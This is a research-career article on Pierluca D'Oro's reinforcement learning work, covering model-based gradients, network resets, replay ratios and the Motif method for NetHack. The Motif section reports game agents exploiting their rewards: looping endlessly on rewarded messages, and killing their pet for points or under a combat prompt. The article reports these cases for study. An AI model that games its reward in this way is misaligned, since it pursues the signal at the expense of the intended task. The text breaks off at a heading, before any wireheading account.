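# Pierluca D'Oro: career and research in reinforcement learning and AI agents

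## Career in outline and early theory of model-based reinforcement learning

Pierluca D'Oro is an Italian computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize reward. He founded Programma Labs, a company that builds tools for human oversight of AI-generated software. He began his RL research by proving theorems about learning algorithms, then ran experiments on how those algorithms fail. Since then he has mostly studied whether the rewards and benchmarks used to train and judge AI agents are reliable.

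D'Oro comes from Catania in Sicily and did his first research at the university there, working with Concetto Spampinato on neural networks that generate video. The project led to a workshop paper in 2018 and an article in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2019. D'Oro recalls in the notes on his publication list that he first trained neural networks on that project. He then took a master's degree at Politecnico di Milano under Marcello Restelli and interned at NNAISENSE, an AI company in Lugano, mainly with Wojciech Jaśkowski. In March 2020 he moved back to Milan for a second internship, on a theory project. When his NNAISENSE work appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year, he listed his affiliation as Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, where Pierre-Luc Bacon and Marc G. Bellemare supervised his doctorate.

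The date of D'Oro's doctorate is not entirely clear. His undated personal site describes him as a PhD student, but it may be out of date. According to AI Engineer's *Pierluca D'Oro*, a 2026 speaker biography, he joined Meta during his PhD, completed the degree, and stayed at Meta for more than three years in all before founding Programma Labs. A doctoral thesis in the Université de Montréal's repository, *Building intuitive reinforcement learning algorithms*, is evidently his, because its abstract covers the subjects of his Mila papers, including "meta dynamic programming", an idealized approach to exploration that he published with Bacon in 2021.

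His papers from Milan and Lugano are earlier. The two main ones are both about which of a learning agent's errors matter, since an agent has to estimate many things about its world and will get some of them wrong.

### Policies, critics and models

At each step of an RL problem the agent observes a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted so that a reward *t* steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The agent tries to raise J, the expected return of its policy.

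Q(s,a) is the return an agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following its policy from then on. The agent isn't given this function, so many algorithms learn an estimate of it, called the critic. A learned model p̂ estimates the environment's true dynamics p by predicting the next state from a state and an action. Model-based RL uses such a model mainly to reduce real interaction, which is slow and expensive for a robot, whereas simulated interaction requires only computation.

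If the policy has adjustable parameters, as a neural network does, the agent can improve it by small steps in the direction that raises J fastest. That direction is the policy gradient. For a policy that picks its actions at random from a distribution, a standard theorem gives

∇J = 1/(1−γ) · E[ ∇log π(a|s) · Q(s,a) ]

where E is a discounted average over the states and actions that the policy visits. The first factor inside the brackets, the score, measures how strongly a change in the parameters would alter the probability of the action. Where the policy has settled on one action and small parameter changes leave it there, the score is zero. The second factor measures how good the action is.

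### Learning a model for the sake of the gradient

The usual way to learn a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that gives the highest probability to the transitions in the data and weights every recorded transition equally. In *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2019) argue that this wastes the capacity of a simple model. If the agent already behaves in a fixed way in some region and has no reason to change, or if its policy almost never takes it there, better predictions about that region cannot help it learn. A model too simple to fit everything should fit the other regions instead.

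Amir-massoud Farahmand, André Barreto and Daniel Nikovski had already proposed in 2017 to judge a model by the errors it causes in computing values, and D'Oro names Farahmand's work on "decision-aware" model learning as the inspiration for the paper. That work covered methods that learn values but had no counterpart for methods that follow a policy gradient, and it did not account for the agent's current policy. D'Oro wrote the paper during his master's research with Alberto Maria Metelli, Andrea Tirinzoni, Matteo Papini and Restelli, and it appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020. He remembers it as the project that taught him, the hard way, to formalize a problem precisely. The group knew it wanted a model tailored to its use in RL, and he spent several months at a whiteboard working out what that meant.

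What it came to mean was a particular mixture of real and imaginary experience. The algorithm, GAMPS, works from a fixed batch of recorded trajectories and cannot collect more. It takes the states and actions in the gradient formula from these real trajectories and uses the learned model only to compute Q. A gradient computed wholly from real returns would be very noisy, and one computed wholly inside the model would carry the model's mistakes into every state it visited. The mixture confines the model's errors to one factor. The paper then bounds the damage they can do there:

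gradient error ≤ γ√2 · Z · R_max / (1−γ)² · √( E_η[ KL(p‖p̂) ] )

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, Z is the average size of the score, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's predicted distribution over next states is from the true one. The constant in front is large, about 14,000 times Z · R_max when γ = 0.99, so few people would use the inequality to certify an actual gradient. The inequality is useful because it averages over the distribution η, which favours the states and actions an agent is likely to reach after passing through ones where the score is large. Averaging over ordinary visits instead gives a looser bound, and minimizing that bound is equivalent to maximum likelihood.

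To minimize the tighter bound, GAMPS still fits the model by likelihood but multiplies each transition by a weight. For the transition at step *t* of a trajectory, the weight is

γᵗ · ρ · (sum of the sizes of the scores up to step t)

The discount γᵗ gives later transitions less weight. The importance ratio ρ is the probability of the actions so far under the current policy divided by their probability under the policy that collected the data. It reduces the influence of behaviour the agent has since abandoned. The accumulated score gives more weight to transitions that follow decisions the agent could still change. The algorithm fits the model with these weights, estimates Q by averaging the returns of simulated trajectories, and updates the policy with a gradient step. It then recomputes the weights for the new policy and repeats the process.

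A second theorem deals with limited data. The error of the estimated gradient splits into a part that shrinks as the number of trajectories N grows, at a rate of roughly N^(−1/4), and a part that remains because no model in the chosen class fits perfectly. Halving the first part therefore takes sixteen times the data. A simpler class of models makes the first part smaller and the second potentially larger, but the weighting reduces this tradeoff because the model has to fit well only where η has its mass. The theorem assumes that the importance ratios and scores do not produce infinite variance, that the class of models has limited complexity, and that the agent can compute Q exactly from its model. The simplest condition for avoiding infinite variance is a uniform bound on each quantity, which the paper describes as often unrealistic. The theorem also covers only one iteration, so it does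 not guarantee that thirty gradient steps in a row will end at a good policy.

In their smallest and most telling experiment, D'Oro and colleagues used a five-by-five grid with two areas in which the same four actions move the agent in different directions. The starting policy is deterministic in the lower area and random in the upper one. The model is deliberately crude. It takes the action as input but not the state, so it can describe either area but not both. Maximum likelihood produces a compromise based on how often each transition occurs. The gradient-aware weighting ignores a trajectory that begins in the lower area for as long as it stays there, because its accumulated score is zero. The group trained both models on 1,000 trajectories, tested them on another 1,000 and averaged the results over ten runs.

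| Training of the model | Accuracy of next-state prediction | Mean squared error in Q | Cosine similarity to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.765 | 11.8 | 0.449 |
| Gradient-aware (GAMPS) | 0.357 | 633.8 | 1.000 |

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the estimated gradient points in exactly the right direction. The model that got most next states wrong, and whose values were far off, gave a perfect gradient direction, while the more accurate model gave a poor one. This happened because the score is zero in the lower area, and the gradient formula multiplies Q by the score, so errors in Q there have no effect.

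The grid was designed so that the effect could appear at full strength. With varying amounts of data on this grid, GAMPS reached higher returns than the maximum-likelihood version and two classical model-free algorithms, though every method struggled with very few trajectories. The other experiments test whether any of this advantage remains on less convenient problems. In a simulated minigolf game, the agent chooses how hard to hit the ball on a course where the far third has higher friction. It loses 1 point for each stroke that falls short and 100 for overshooting. From 50 recorded trajectories, GAMPS learned a policy that reached the hole most of the time, and it beat the baselines. It also beat them on a simulated three-link swimming robot with 100 trajectories. This result is more interesting because the model was a neural network with much more capacity, so the argument from scarce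 capacity applies less. All three tasks are small, with twenty runs on the grid and ten on each of the other two. The paper also lists two practical weaknesses: the algorithm has to refit its model on all the data at every iteration, and errors compound when it rolls the model forward.

### A critic with the right slope

D'Oro writes that he was trying out mostly theoretical ideas at NNAISENSE when he and Jaśkowski noticed that the ideas from his master's thesis also applied to actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) and a critic together. He describes the resulting algorithm as simple, backed by theory, and effective out of the box, and credits the project with forming the core of his research taste in the years that followed.

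D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, consider policies that output one definite action, such as a torque for a robot's joint, with no randomness. For these the policy gradient takes another form:

∇J = 1/(1−γ) · E[ ∇ₐQ(s,a) · ∇π(s) ], with a = π(s)

The term ∇ₐQ is the slope of Q with respect to the action and gives the direction in which the action should move. The term ∇π converts that direction into a change in the policy's parameters. The value of Q does not appear in the formula, yet temporal-difference learning, the standard way to train a critic, fits only the values.

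A critic can estimate values accurately and still move the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose that in some state the true value of an action is Q(a) = 10 − (a − 2)², so the best action is 2, and the policy currently outputs 1. The true value there is 9 and the slope is +2, so the policy should raise its action. A critic equal to Q(a) − 0.05 · sin(100(a − 1)) has an error that never exceeds 0.05 and is zero at a = 1, but its slope there is 2 − 5 = −3. A gradient step of size 0.01 therefore lowers the action to 0.97, where the true return is 8.94. The correct slope would have raised it to 1.02, for a return of 9.04. A critic that overestimated every action by 100 would still produce the correct step, because its slope would be right.

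The paper shows that the error in the policy gradient is at most L/(1−γ) times the average error in the critic's slope, where L limits how sharply the policy's output can change with its parameters. A designer can therefore limit the gradient error by minimizing the slope error. The result assumes a deterministic, differentiable policy and an environment smooth enough for the gradient formula to hold, and it follows almost directly from that formula.

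Minimizing it takes more work, since nobody knows the true slope. Temporal-difference learning meets the same difficulty with values and gets round it by comparing the critic with itself one step later. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r(s,a) + γ · Q̂(s′,π(s′)) − Q̂(s,a)

where s′ is the next state and Q̂ the critic. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. D'Oro and Jaśkowski's algorithm, MAGE, pushes the slope of δ with respect to the action towards zero. A different action would have led to a different next state, so computing that slope means differentiating through the environment. The agent cannot do this with the real environment, and so MAGE learns a differentiable model and works through that. A purely model-free method has no way to carry out this step. Most model-based algorithms of the period used their models only as a source of extra transitions.

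The loss that MAGE minimizes has two terms:

‖∇ₐδ‖ + λ · |δ|

The second term is the ordinary temporal-difference error, weighted by λ, which is 0.2 in the main experiments. The bound gives no reason for this term, which was added because the algorithm failed without it. With λ = 0 on a simple pendulum task, even with the exact dynamics in place of a learned model, the critic soon became almost flat everywhere and the policy learned nothing useful. The paper describes the root cause as unknown. The theorem does not fully cover the algorithm, because it concerns the error against the true Q, whereas MAGE minimizes a stand-in that depends on the critic's own estimates and on an imperfect model, plus the temporal-difference term.

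The evidence for MAGE is therefore experimental. D'Oro and Jaśkowski built it on TD3, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, and compared it on simulated control tasks with plain TD3, a data-efficient TD3 that makes ten updates for every step in the environment, and Dyna-TD3. Dyna-TD3 is the most informative comparison because it uses the same learned model as MAGE and differs only in training its critic in the ordinary way. Over the first 100,000 steps, with five runs per task, MAGE learned at least as fast as all three on every task. Dyna-TD3 showed no general advantage over the data-efficient TD3, so MAGE's gain did not come merely from having a model. The extra updates made TD3 worse on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. D'Oro later studied this kind of failure at Mila.

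The MAGE paper tests its explanation for the method's success by freezing a random policy on the pendulum task, training only the critics, and comparing their slopes with the true ones. MAGE's slopes grew steadily more accurate, while the ordinarily trained critic failed completely to predict the true slopes. This supports the explanation, but the paper acknowledges that ordinary critics still train reasonably good policies, even with slopes that are very far from the truth. Accurate slopes therefore seem helpful but less necessary than the gradient formula suggests, and the paper does not explain why.

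Longer runs on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, show a more modest advantage. MAGE reached a maximum average return of 9,661 after 3 million steps, against 8,373 for Dyna-TD3 after the same number and 9,637 for plain TD3 after 10 million. MAGE thus matched TD3 with less than a third of the experience. Its lead over Dyna-TD3 is less certain, because the paper reports spreads of 2,821 for MAGE and 1,860 for Dyna-TD3 over only five trials each. MAGE also takes about twice as long to train as Dyna-TD3, because it has to differentiate twice. It also needs the slope of the reward function, which the main experiments supplied, though performance fell only slightly when the agent learned the reward function from data instead.

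### Learning about one policy from another

During his 2020 internship in Milan, D'Oro worked with Metelli, Papini and Restelli on a theoretical question about exploration. *Policy Optimization as Online Learning with Mediator Feedback* (Metelli, Papini et al., 2020) uses the fact that an agent sees the whole trajectory behind each return ("mediator feedback"). The agent can therefore use importance ratios to estimate from one policy's trajectories how well another would do. The paper's algorithm, RANDOMIST, adds random noise to these estimates and runs whichever policy then looks best. Its expected regret, the total return lost by not always running the best policy, stays below a constant if every policy's trajectories are sufficiently informative about every other's, and otherwise grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proofs assume bounded returns and a finite set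 of policies. Most practical controllers have continuous parameters, and for these the paper offers only a heuristic version, which beat its baselines over five runs on a standard task of driving an underpowered car up a hill.

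## Experiments at Mila on how deep reinforcement learning fails and recovers

At NNAISENSE, D'Oro had seen extra updates make TD3 worse on one task. At Mila, he and several colleagues tried to find out why agents often don't learn more from their data when they train on it more. Unlike the Milan papers, this work has almost no theorems. The group changed one thing about how an agent trains and compared that agent with an otherwise identical one.

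The agents in these experiments use neural networks for the critic and for the policy, if it is separate. They store past transitions in a replay buffer. For each update, the agent draws a small random batch from the buffer and adjusts its networks to fit it. The replay ratio is the number of updates per environment step.

### Overfitting to the first experiences

D'Oro recalls that the first project began when Evgenii Nikishin noticed that resetting a network's parameters sometimes improved an agent unexpectedly. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the improvement to a flaw it calls the primacy bias, in which the agent overfits its earliest experiences, damaging the rest of its learning. Nikishin, Max Schwarzer and D'Oro contributed equally to the paper, co-written with Bacon and Aaron Courville.

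An agent that uses replay trains on early data far more often than on late data. If it makes one update per step, each on 256 transitions drawn evenly from everything it has stored, then by step T it will have trained on a transition from step *i* about 256 · ln(T/i) times. In a run of 500,000 steps, that is about 1,000 times for a transition from step 10,000 and about five times for one from step 490,000. A higher replay ratio multiplies both numbers. The early transitions also come from a barely trained policy, and an agent that learns badly from them then collects poor data.

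The group first tested an extreme case. They trained Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, to make a simulated four-legged robot run. One agent trained normally, with one update per step. The other collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then trained normally. This second agent never recovered, even after almost a million new transitions. The setup was unrealistic, so the experiment shows that overfitting to early data can do lasting damage to an agent's learning, but not that this happens in practice.

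The second experiment is closer to practice and, I think, would persuade more people.

The group trained SAC on the same task with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then trained a new agent, identical but with fresh networks, starting with the failed agent's replay buffer. Over ten runs, the new agent's returns rose quickly and approached the best possible. The failed agent had therefore collected good enough data, but its networks could no longer learn from it.

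This suggests regularly reinitializing the last few layers of the networks, or all of them, while keeping the replay buffer. A new network learns evenly from everything stored before the reset, so the earliest transitions lose most of their extra influence. How much to reset depends on the algorithm. For SAC, the group reset every layer, usually every 200,000 steps. For SPR, which learns to play Atari games from the screen, they reset only the last of five layers every 20,000 steps, because the earlier layers hold visual features that take a lot of training to relearn. For DrQ, which learns continuous control from images, they reset the last three of seven layers.

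They tested SPR on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that gives the agent about two hours of play in each. They tested the other two algorithms on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results, with 95% confidence intervals. An Atari score of 1 corresponds to human performance.

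| Algorithm | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR (Atari 100k) | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
| SAC (Control Suite) | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ (Control Suite, from images) | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

The gains are between 26% and 34%, though the two intervals for SAC overlap. Each figure uses the best settings found for that version of the algorithm, so this comparison is fairer than the paper's most striking one, in which resets more than doubled SAC's performance at 32 updates per step. At that setting, overtraining had badly hurt the agent without resets. For SPR, the gain was over 40% at four updates per step.

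Resets did not help on every task. SAC already succeeded at making a simulated cheetah run, and each reset only caused a brief drop in performance. The agent usually recovered within a few thousand steps because it still had the data in its buffer. When the group emptied the buffer as well, performance suffered greatly. On another task, DrQ had to swing up a pole and received a reward only when it succeeded. About 2% of the trajectories in its buffer reached the goal, but the agent learned nothing from them until the group added resets. Someone who hadn't looked inside the buffer would probably have blamed poor exploration.

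Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when resets should work, that the designer has to choose how often to reset, and that the temporary drop in performance after a reset may be unacceptable where every episode matters.

### More updates from the same data

If resets let an agent keep learning from its buffer, it might also be able to make far more updates per step. D'Oro, Schwarzer, Nikishin, Bacon, Bellemare and Courville pursue this idea in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* (2023), which ICLR placed in its top 5% of papers. On their poster, they explain the problem somewhat differently from the earlier paper. They argue that neural networks gradually lose their ability to learn as they make updates, that a high replay ratio uses up this ability before the agent has collected enough data, and that resetting restores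 it.

The important change was to schedule resets by the number of updates. The earlier experiments reset SAC after a fixed number of environment steps, so at 32 updates per step a network went through 6.4 million updates before it was replaced. In the new algorithm, SR-SAC (for "scaled-by-resetting"), an agent that updates more often also resets more often. Sony (2024) published an implementation whose default is a reset every 2.56 million updates. For a run of 500,000 steps, that works out roughly as follows:

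| Updates per step | Updates in the run | Steps between resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 million | 2.56 million (no reset during the run) |
| 32 | 16 million | 80,000 |
| 128 | 64 million | 20,000 |

If an update took one millisecond, the run would spend about eight minutes on learning at a ratio of 1 and almost eighteen hours at 128, with the same number of interactions. In a thread announcing the paper, D'Oro (2023) presents this as a choice for the designer, who can raise the ratio when data are hard to collect and lower it when computation is limited. Eighteen hours of computing may be preferable to running a physical robot for more hours, but with a fast simulator it would usually make more sense to collect more data.

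D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues trained their agents with about ten times as many updates as usual and significantly improved their scores on Atari 100k and the Control Suite. The results were the best for model-free algorithms at the time. According to D'Oro, the group also found that some of the training could happen offline, with no new interaction, but that even a tiny amount of fresh data made a difference. An agent that never tries out its current policy cannot discover where its value estimates are wrong.

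D'Oro's thesis, *Building intuitive reinforcement learning algorithms*, gives replay-ratio scaling more prominence than the primacy bias, which it treats as preparatory work. Later in 2023, Schwarzer extended the Atari work with an agent called BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"). BBF roughly doubled the score of SR-SPR, the Atari version of the 2023 method, with nearly the same amount of computation. It kept the resets but used a much larger network, which was another way, besides more updates, to turn computation into better scores. *From "Bigger, Better, Faster" to "Smaller, Sparser, Stranger"*, a later blog post, calls the larger network important to BBF's final performance.

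Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues object in *CrossQ* (2024) that methods with 20 critic updates per step require a great deal of computation. They propose a lighter algorithm based on batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale. *SPEQ* (2025) compares several high-ratio methods with plain SAC on four simulated control tasks and finds the tradeoff D'Oro described, in which the high-ratio methods finish with better policies but need far more updates and training time. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) show that a designer can estimate from smaller runs how an algorithm will perform with more data or computation, provided that the other settings are adjusted to limit overfitting and the loss of learning ability.

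### What a reset repairs

A reset removes whatever has gone wrong in a network without identifying it, so critics can fairly say that it treats a symptom. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have shifted from early overfitting as an explanation to causes they can measure inside the network. Some neurons "die", giving the same output whatever the input, and so stop learning. Weights can grow so large that an ordinary update barely changes them. The network's internal features can also become redundant, so it no longer distinguishes states that require different actions.

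Any of these could explain the experiments of 2022. Making 100,000 updates on 100 transitions might kill neurons, inflate weights or do both, and a fresh network has neither problem, so the success of resets doesn't show which explanation is right. The paper's definition of the primacy bias was broad enough to allow for several causes, and the 2023 poster already described the problem as a loss of the ability to learn. The experiment with the failed agent's buffer showed only that the data were adequate and the trained networks were the obstacle, whatever the mechanism. That is enough to justify a reset, but someone who knew the exact cause might be able to fix it without throwing away a trained network.

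Some evidence suggests that this is possible. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li and colleagues (2023) measure the temporal-difference error on transitions held back from training and choose whichever form of regularization keeps it low. This worked across the Control Suite and another set of standard tasks. However, Nikishin and colleagues had found that weight penalties and dropout, two common forms of regularization, did not overcome the primacy bias as resets did. The results may be compatible, because Li and colleagues choose the regularizer during training instead of using the same one for every task.

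*Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that a version of CrossQ that also normalizes the network's weights scales reliably to five updates per step without resets. This challenges the need for resets more directly and supports the view that growing weights are part of the problem. But five updates per step is far below 128, so the result doesn't show that normalization could replace resets at the highest ratios.

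*AltNet* (2025) keeps the resets but is designed to avoid their main practical drawback, which is that the agent must act with an untrained policy after each one. It uses two networks, one of which acts while the other learns from the same experience. When the active network is due for a reset, the other takes over. The paper also reproduces the original problem: SAC improved when the replay ratio rose from 1 to 8 but did substantially worse at 32. AltNet learned more from each interaction than SAC did at any ratio, with fewer updates. Periodic resets thus remained useful three years after the first paper, though the case for combining them with very high replay ratios had weakened.

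### One update away from failure

Resets help an agent that has stopped improving, but agents can also learn a good policy and then suddenly perform badly. Nate Rahn and D'Oro, who contributed equally, investigate why in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (2023), written with Harley Wiltzer, Bacon and Bellemare. They study the "return landscape", the function that maps a policy's parameters to the return the policy earns. The policies and environments are deterministic and every episode starts from the same state, so any difference in return must come from the parameters.

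For each of 600 policies, the group made 1,000 separate single updates, each from a different random batch, and measured the resulting returns. The policies came from ten points in each training run, with 20 runs each for SAC, TD3 and PPO, another widely used algorithm. Policies with similar average returns often had very different spreads. For many of them, up to roughly 10% of single updates led to unexpectedly poor returns, which the paper defines as less than half the most common return.

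An average can hide this. Suppose one policy earns 3,000 after every update, and another earns 3,300 after 90 updates out of 100 and 300 after the other ten. Both average 3,000, but few engineers would choose the second for a robot. The group found a similar pair of policies for a simulated one-legged hopper. One hopped upright and was very stable, while the other leaned into a curved gait that was sometimes faster but more likely to end in a fall.

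The group compared successful and failing policies produced by single updates to the same parent policy. The two usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep and suddenly fell over or got stuck in a position where it earned very little. Most of its behaviour was still good, so the update had not erased what the agent had learned.

Rahn and colleagues then studied the larger shape of the landscape by blending the parameters of two policies in varying proportions. In each environment, they tested 500 pairs of policies from the same run and 500 pairs from different runs. Blends of policies from different runs often performed terribly, but blends from the same run almost never did, even when more than 100,000 updates separated the two policies. The same-run result is surprising because an average of two large neural networks isn't guaranteed to behave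 sensibly. It also means that a stable policy may be reachable from an unstable one without passing through a region of bad performance.

To find such a path, the paper's procedure filters the updates that TD3 proposes. Before accepting one, it makes many further trial updates from both the current policy and the proposed one, runs the resulting policies, and compares the average return of the worst cases in each group. If that average is too much lower for the proposed policy, the procedure rejects the update and restores the networks and buffer. After only 40 gradient steps, it had reduced the probability of severe drops more than ordinary TD3 had.

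The experiment shows that steadier policies exist nearby, but training with this procedure would take a lot of simulation. With 100 trial policies on each side and episodes of 1,000 steps, evaluating one update could take 200,000 simulated steps, and evaluating 40 could take eight million. Entire SAC and TD3 training runs used only one million. *Moments Matter* (2026) accepts that noisy neighbourhoods cause instability, but it also criticises the procedure for the computation it needs and proposes a method that needs less, based on return distributions.

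The training algorithm also affects how sensitive the final policy is to changes in its parameters. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how large a perturbation to a policy's parameters makes half of 64 perturbed copies fail at the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which improve a policy by testing random variations of it, tolerated perturbations 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies did, depending on the definition of failure. This makes sense, since a policy whose variations fail would score badly during training. The tasks were simple control problems and small grid worlds, so the advantage may not carry over to the simulated robots that Rahn and colleagues studied.

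### Learning from other agents' data

Zhixuan Lin's project with D'Oro, Nikishin and Courville began with a question about combining resets with ensembles, which are groups of agents that learn together. An ensemble can explore more widely than a single agent because its members try different things. The members usually share all their data. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found that individual members can perform much worse than an agent trained alone. In an ensemble of ten that share the work equally, each member produces only a tenth of its own training data. The rest comes from the other members' policies, so a member may rarely see the consequences of its own mistakes.

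A larger buffer did not reliably solve the problem, and shrinking the ensemble reduced its benefits. The group's remedy, CERL, trains each member to predict the other members' value functions as well as its own, which helps it learn more useful internal features. CERL reduced the performance loss in both Atari-style games and continuous control. The result fits with the replay-ratio work, where even a little of an agent's own fresh data was valuable.

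D'Oro also co-authored a 2024 paper on transformer world models that, like MAGE, improves a policy by differentiating through a learned model. According to the abstract listed by Mila, gradients take an indirect path through common transformer models over long horizons, but the paper's "Actions World Models" give them a more direct path and produced better policies than competitive baselines.

MR.Q is a 2025 algorithm from a team that was led by Scott Fujimoto and included D'Oro. It trains internal features to predict what a model-based agent would predict, and arranges them so that an action's value is approximately a weighted sum of them. It never uses these predictions to plan or to simulate experience, which avoids much of the computation and the compounding errors that had affected GAMPS. Many RL algorithms need separate tuning for each benchmark, but MR.Q used the same settings across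 several and was competitive with both specialized and general methods.

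## Rewards from language-model feedback and the NetHack wireheading case

D'Oro's experiments at Mila studied how well an agent learned from a reward that came with the task. In the summer of 2023, at Meta's FAIR laboratory, he began to work on where rewards come from. ChatGPT had left many RL researchers unsure how their field related to language models. Early that summer D'Oro wrote a blog post about this, *To keep doing RL research, stop calling yourself an RL researcher*, which is evidently the post he later described as pivotal. A few months afterwards, in the TalkRL podcast episode *Pierluca D'Oro and Martin Klissarov on Motif and RLAIF, Noisy Neighborhoods*, he explained that he had meant the title to provoke. His point was that RL researchers study how any agent should make a sequence of decisions, so what they know about exploration and credit assignment (working out which earlier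 actions led to a reward) still applies to agents built with language models.

Martin Klissarov, another Mila student, joined Meta as an intern that June, and he and D'Oro spent several days listing ways to use a language model for decision-making. They tried the obvious one, letting the model choose the actions, on the computer game NetHack. It didn't work, though they thought that much more work on the prompts might have helped. They decided to have the model judge events instead, since evaluating behaviour is often easier than producing it. Klissarov recalls that they wrote code for about a month before they could run anything, and that some evenings they left the office asking each other whether they were crazy.

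Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) presented the resulting method in *Motif*, which appeared at ICLR in 2024. Klissarov and D'Oro led the project equally and tossed a coin for the order of their names. Their co-authors were Shagun Sodhani, Roberta Raileanu, Pascal Vincent, Amy Zhang and Mikael Henaff at Meta, and Bacon at Mila.

### From preferences to a reward

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player explores about fifty levels, fighting monsters and collecting items. Death is permanent. The program builds a new dungeon for every game, so an agent can't memorize a route. The game also runs very fast, which matters for an algorithm that needs billions of steps. On 10% to 20% of screens it prints a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Motif uses these messages as captions for what has just happened.

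The first step is to collect judgements. The team saved about ten million observations from an existing NetHack agent at different stages of its training, without recording its actions or rewards. They drew 500,000 pairs from these observations and gave the messages in each pair to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open language model. They prompted the model to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages, and then choose the first, the second or neither.

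In one example, Llama 2 chose a message that began "There is a staircase up here" and also mentioned an orcish helm over one that reported only solid stone. Its explanation was that a staircase might let the player descend further and that the helm might help in combat. The staircase in that NetHack message leads up, so part of the explanation was wrong, but the choice was still sensible, and Motif keeps only the choice.

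The second step turns the choices into numbers. A small neural network, the reward model, assigns each message a reward r, and the probability that it gives to message *a* being preferred to message *b* is

P(a ≻ b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If the two messages have rewards of 1 and 0, the probability of the first being chosen is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 0.73. Rewards of 3 and 2 give the same probability, because only the difference between the rewards matters. Training adjusts the network to make Llama 2's recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for a pair is −log P of the message that Llama 2 chose. In this example, it is 0.31 if Llama 2 chose the message with reward 1 and 1.31 if it chose the other. When Llama 2 chose neither, the penalty is the average of the two, and training moves the two rewards closer together.

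Before an agent uses these rewards, Motif rescales them and makes two changes:

r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

The threshold ε is the median of the reward distribution, so the agent receives no reward for anything in the less preferred half. This removes noise from an imperfect judge but also discards information. For example, the agent is not penalized for kicking its kitten, even though doing so produced one of the least preferred messages.

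N(m) counts how often the message has appeared in the current game. A message that earns a reward of 1 the first time earns 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third, so an agent that repeated it forever would collect only about 1.2 in total. The method failed without this discount. Llama 2's judgements encouraged the agent to seek armour and weapons, which are useful in NetHack, but the version of the game used for the main task had no actions for using them, and the agent got stuck in endless loops.

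In the last step, an agent learns to play NetHack using PPO. It maximizes either the intrinsic reward alone or a weighted sum of the intrinsic and task rewards. This step does not use the language model. The reward model takes only the game's messages as input, while the agent receives the whole screen.

### What the agents learned

An agent trained only on the intrinsic reward reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself, and training on the sum of the two rewards gave a higher score still. These results are averages over ten runs. The team also tested a version that gave every message the same value, which kept the discount for repetition but discarded Llama 2's judgements. That version was not competitive, so the gain depended on the language model's preferences and not just on a bonus for seeing new text.

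Surprisingly, an agent can do better at a task by ignoring the task's reward. On TalkRL, D'Oro attributed this to the intrinsic reward being much easier to optimize. The intrinsic reward partly reproduces the score, because Llama 2's preferences reflect what earns points, and it favours exploration. It also often rewards an action before the benefit arrives. Opening a door is worth nothing in itself, for example, but the model prefers it because of what usually comes next. In this respect the reward resembles the function Q from D'Oro's earlier papers, which measures future return, so the agent has less credit assignment left to do.

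In the same interview, Klissarov also called these preferences compelling evidence that language models have an abstract model of the world. The staircase example suggests some caution, because a model can rank two messages correctly by associating staircases with progress, without tracking which way the stairs go.

The two rewards also produced different styles of play. Descending earns points, so the agent trained on the score hurried down to levels where it was too weak to survive. The agent trained on Motif's intrinsic reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Each player starts with a pet, and killing it raises the score. The score-trained agent killed its pet in 99.4% of games, while the Motif agent did so in 33.4%, with a spread of 25 percentage points. Klissarov and colleagues present the Motif agent's behaviour as closer to human intuition, which is true,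 although few human players would kill their pet in a third of their games.

Motif also made progress on tasks that give a single reward for reaching the third or fourth level, where agents trained on the task reward alone or with a standard novelty bonus never succeeded. On the easiest such task, reaching the second level, the agent with the novelty bonus ended up doing better than Motif.

The size of the language model mattered. On the third-level task, agents succeeded more often when their rewards came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than from the versions with 13 or 7 billion. So did the prompt. The default one included a sentence of hints about killing monsters, collecting gold and descending, and Motif worked without it but scored lower. By changing that sentence, the team could steer the agent:

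| Prompt asks for | Change from the prompt without hints |
|---|---|
| Collecting gold | 106% more gold |
| Going down the dungeon | 17% more descents |
| Combat | 150% more kills |

The combat prompt did not specify whom to attack, and as a side effect the new reward encouraged attacking the pet, which the default reward strongly disfavoured.

### The hallucinated oracle

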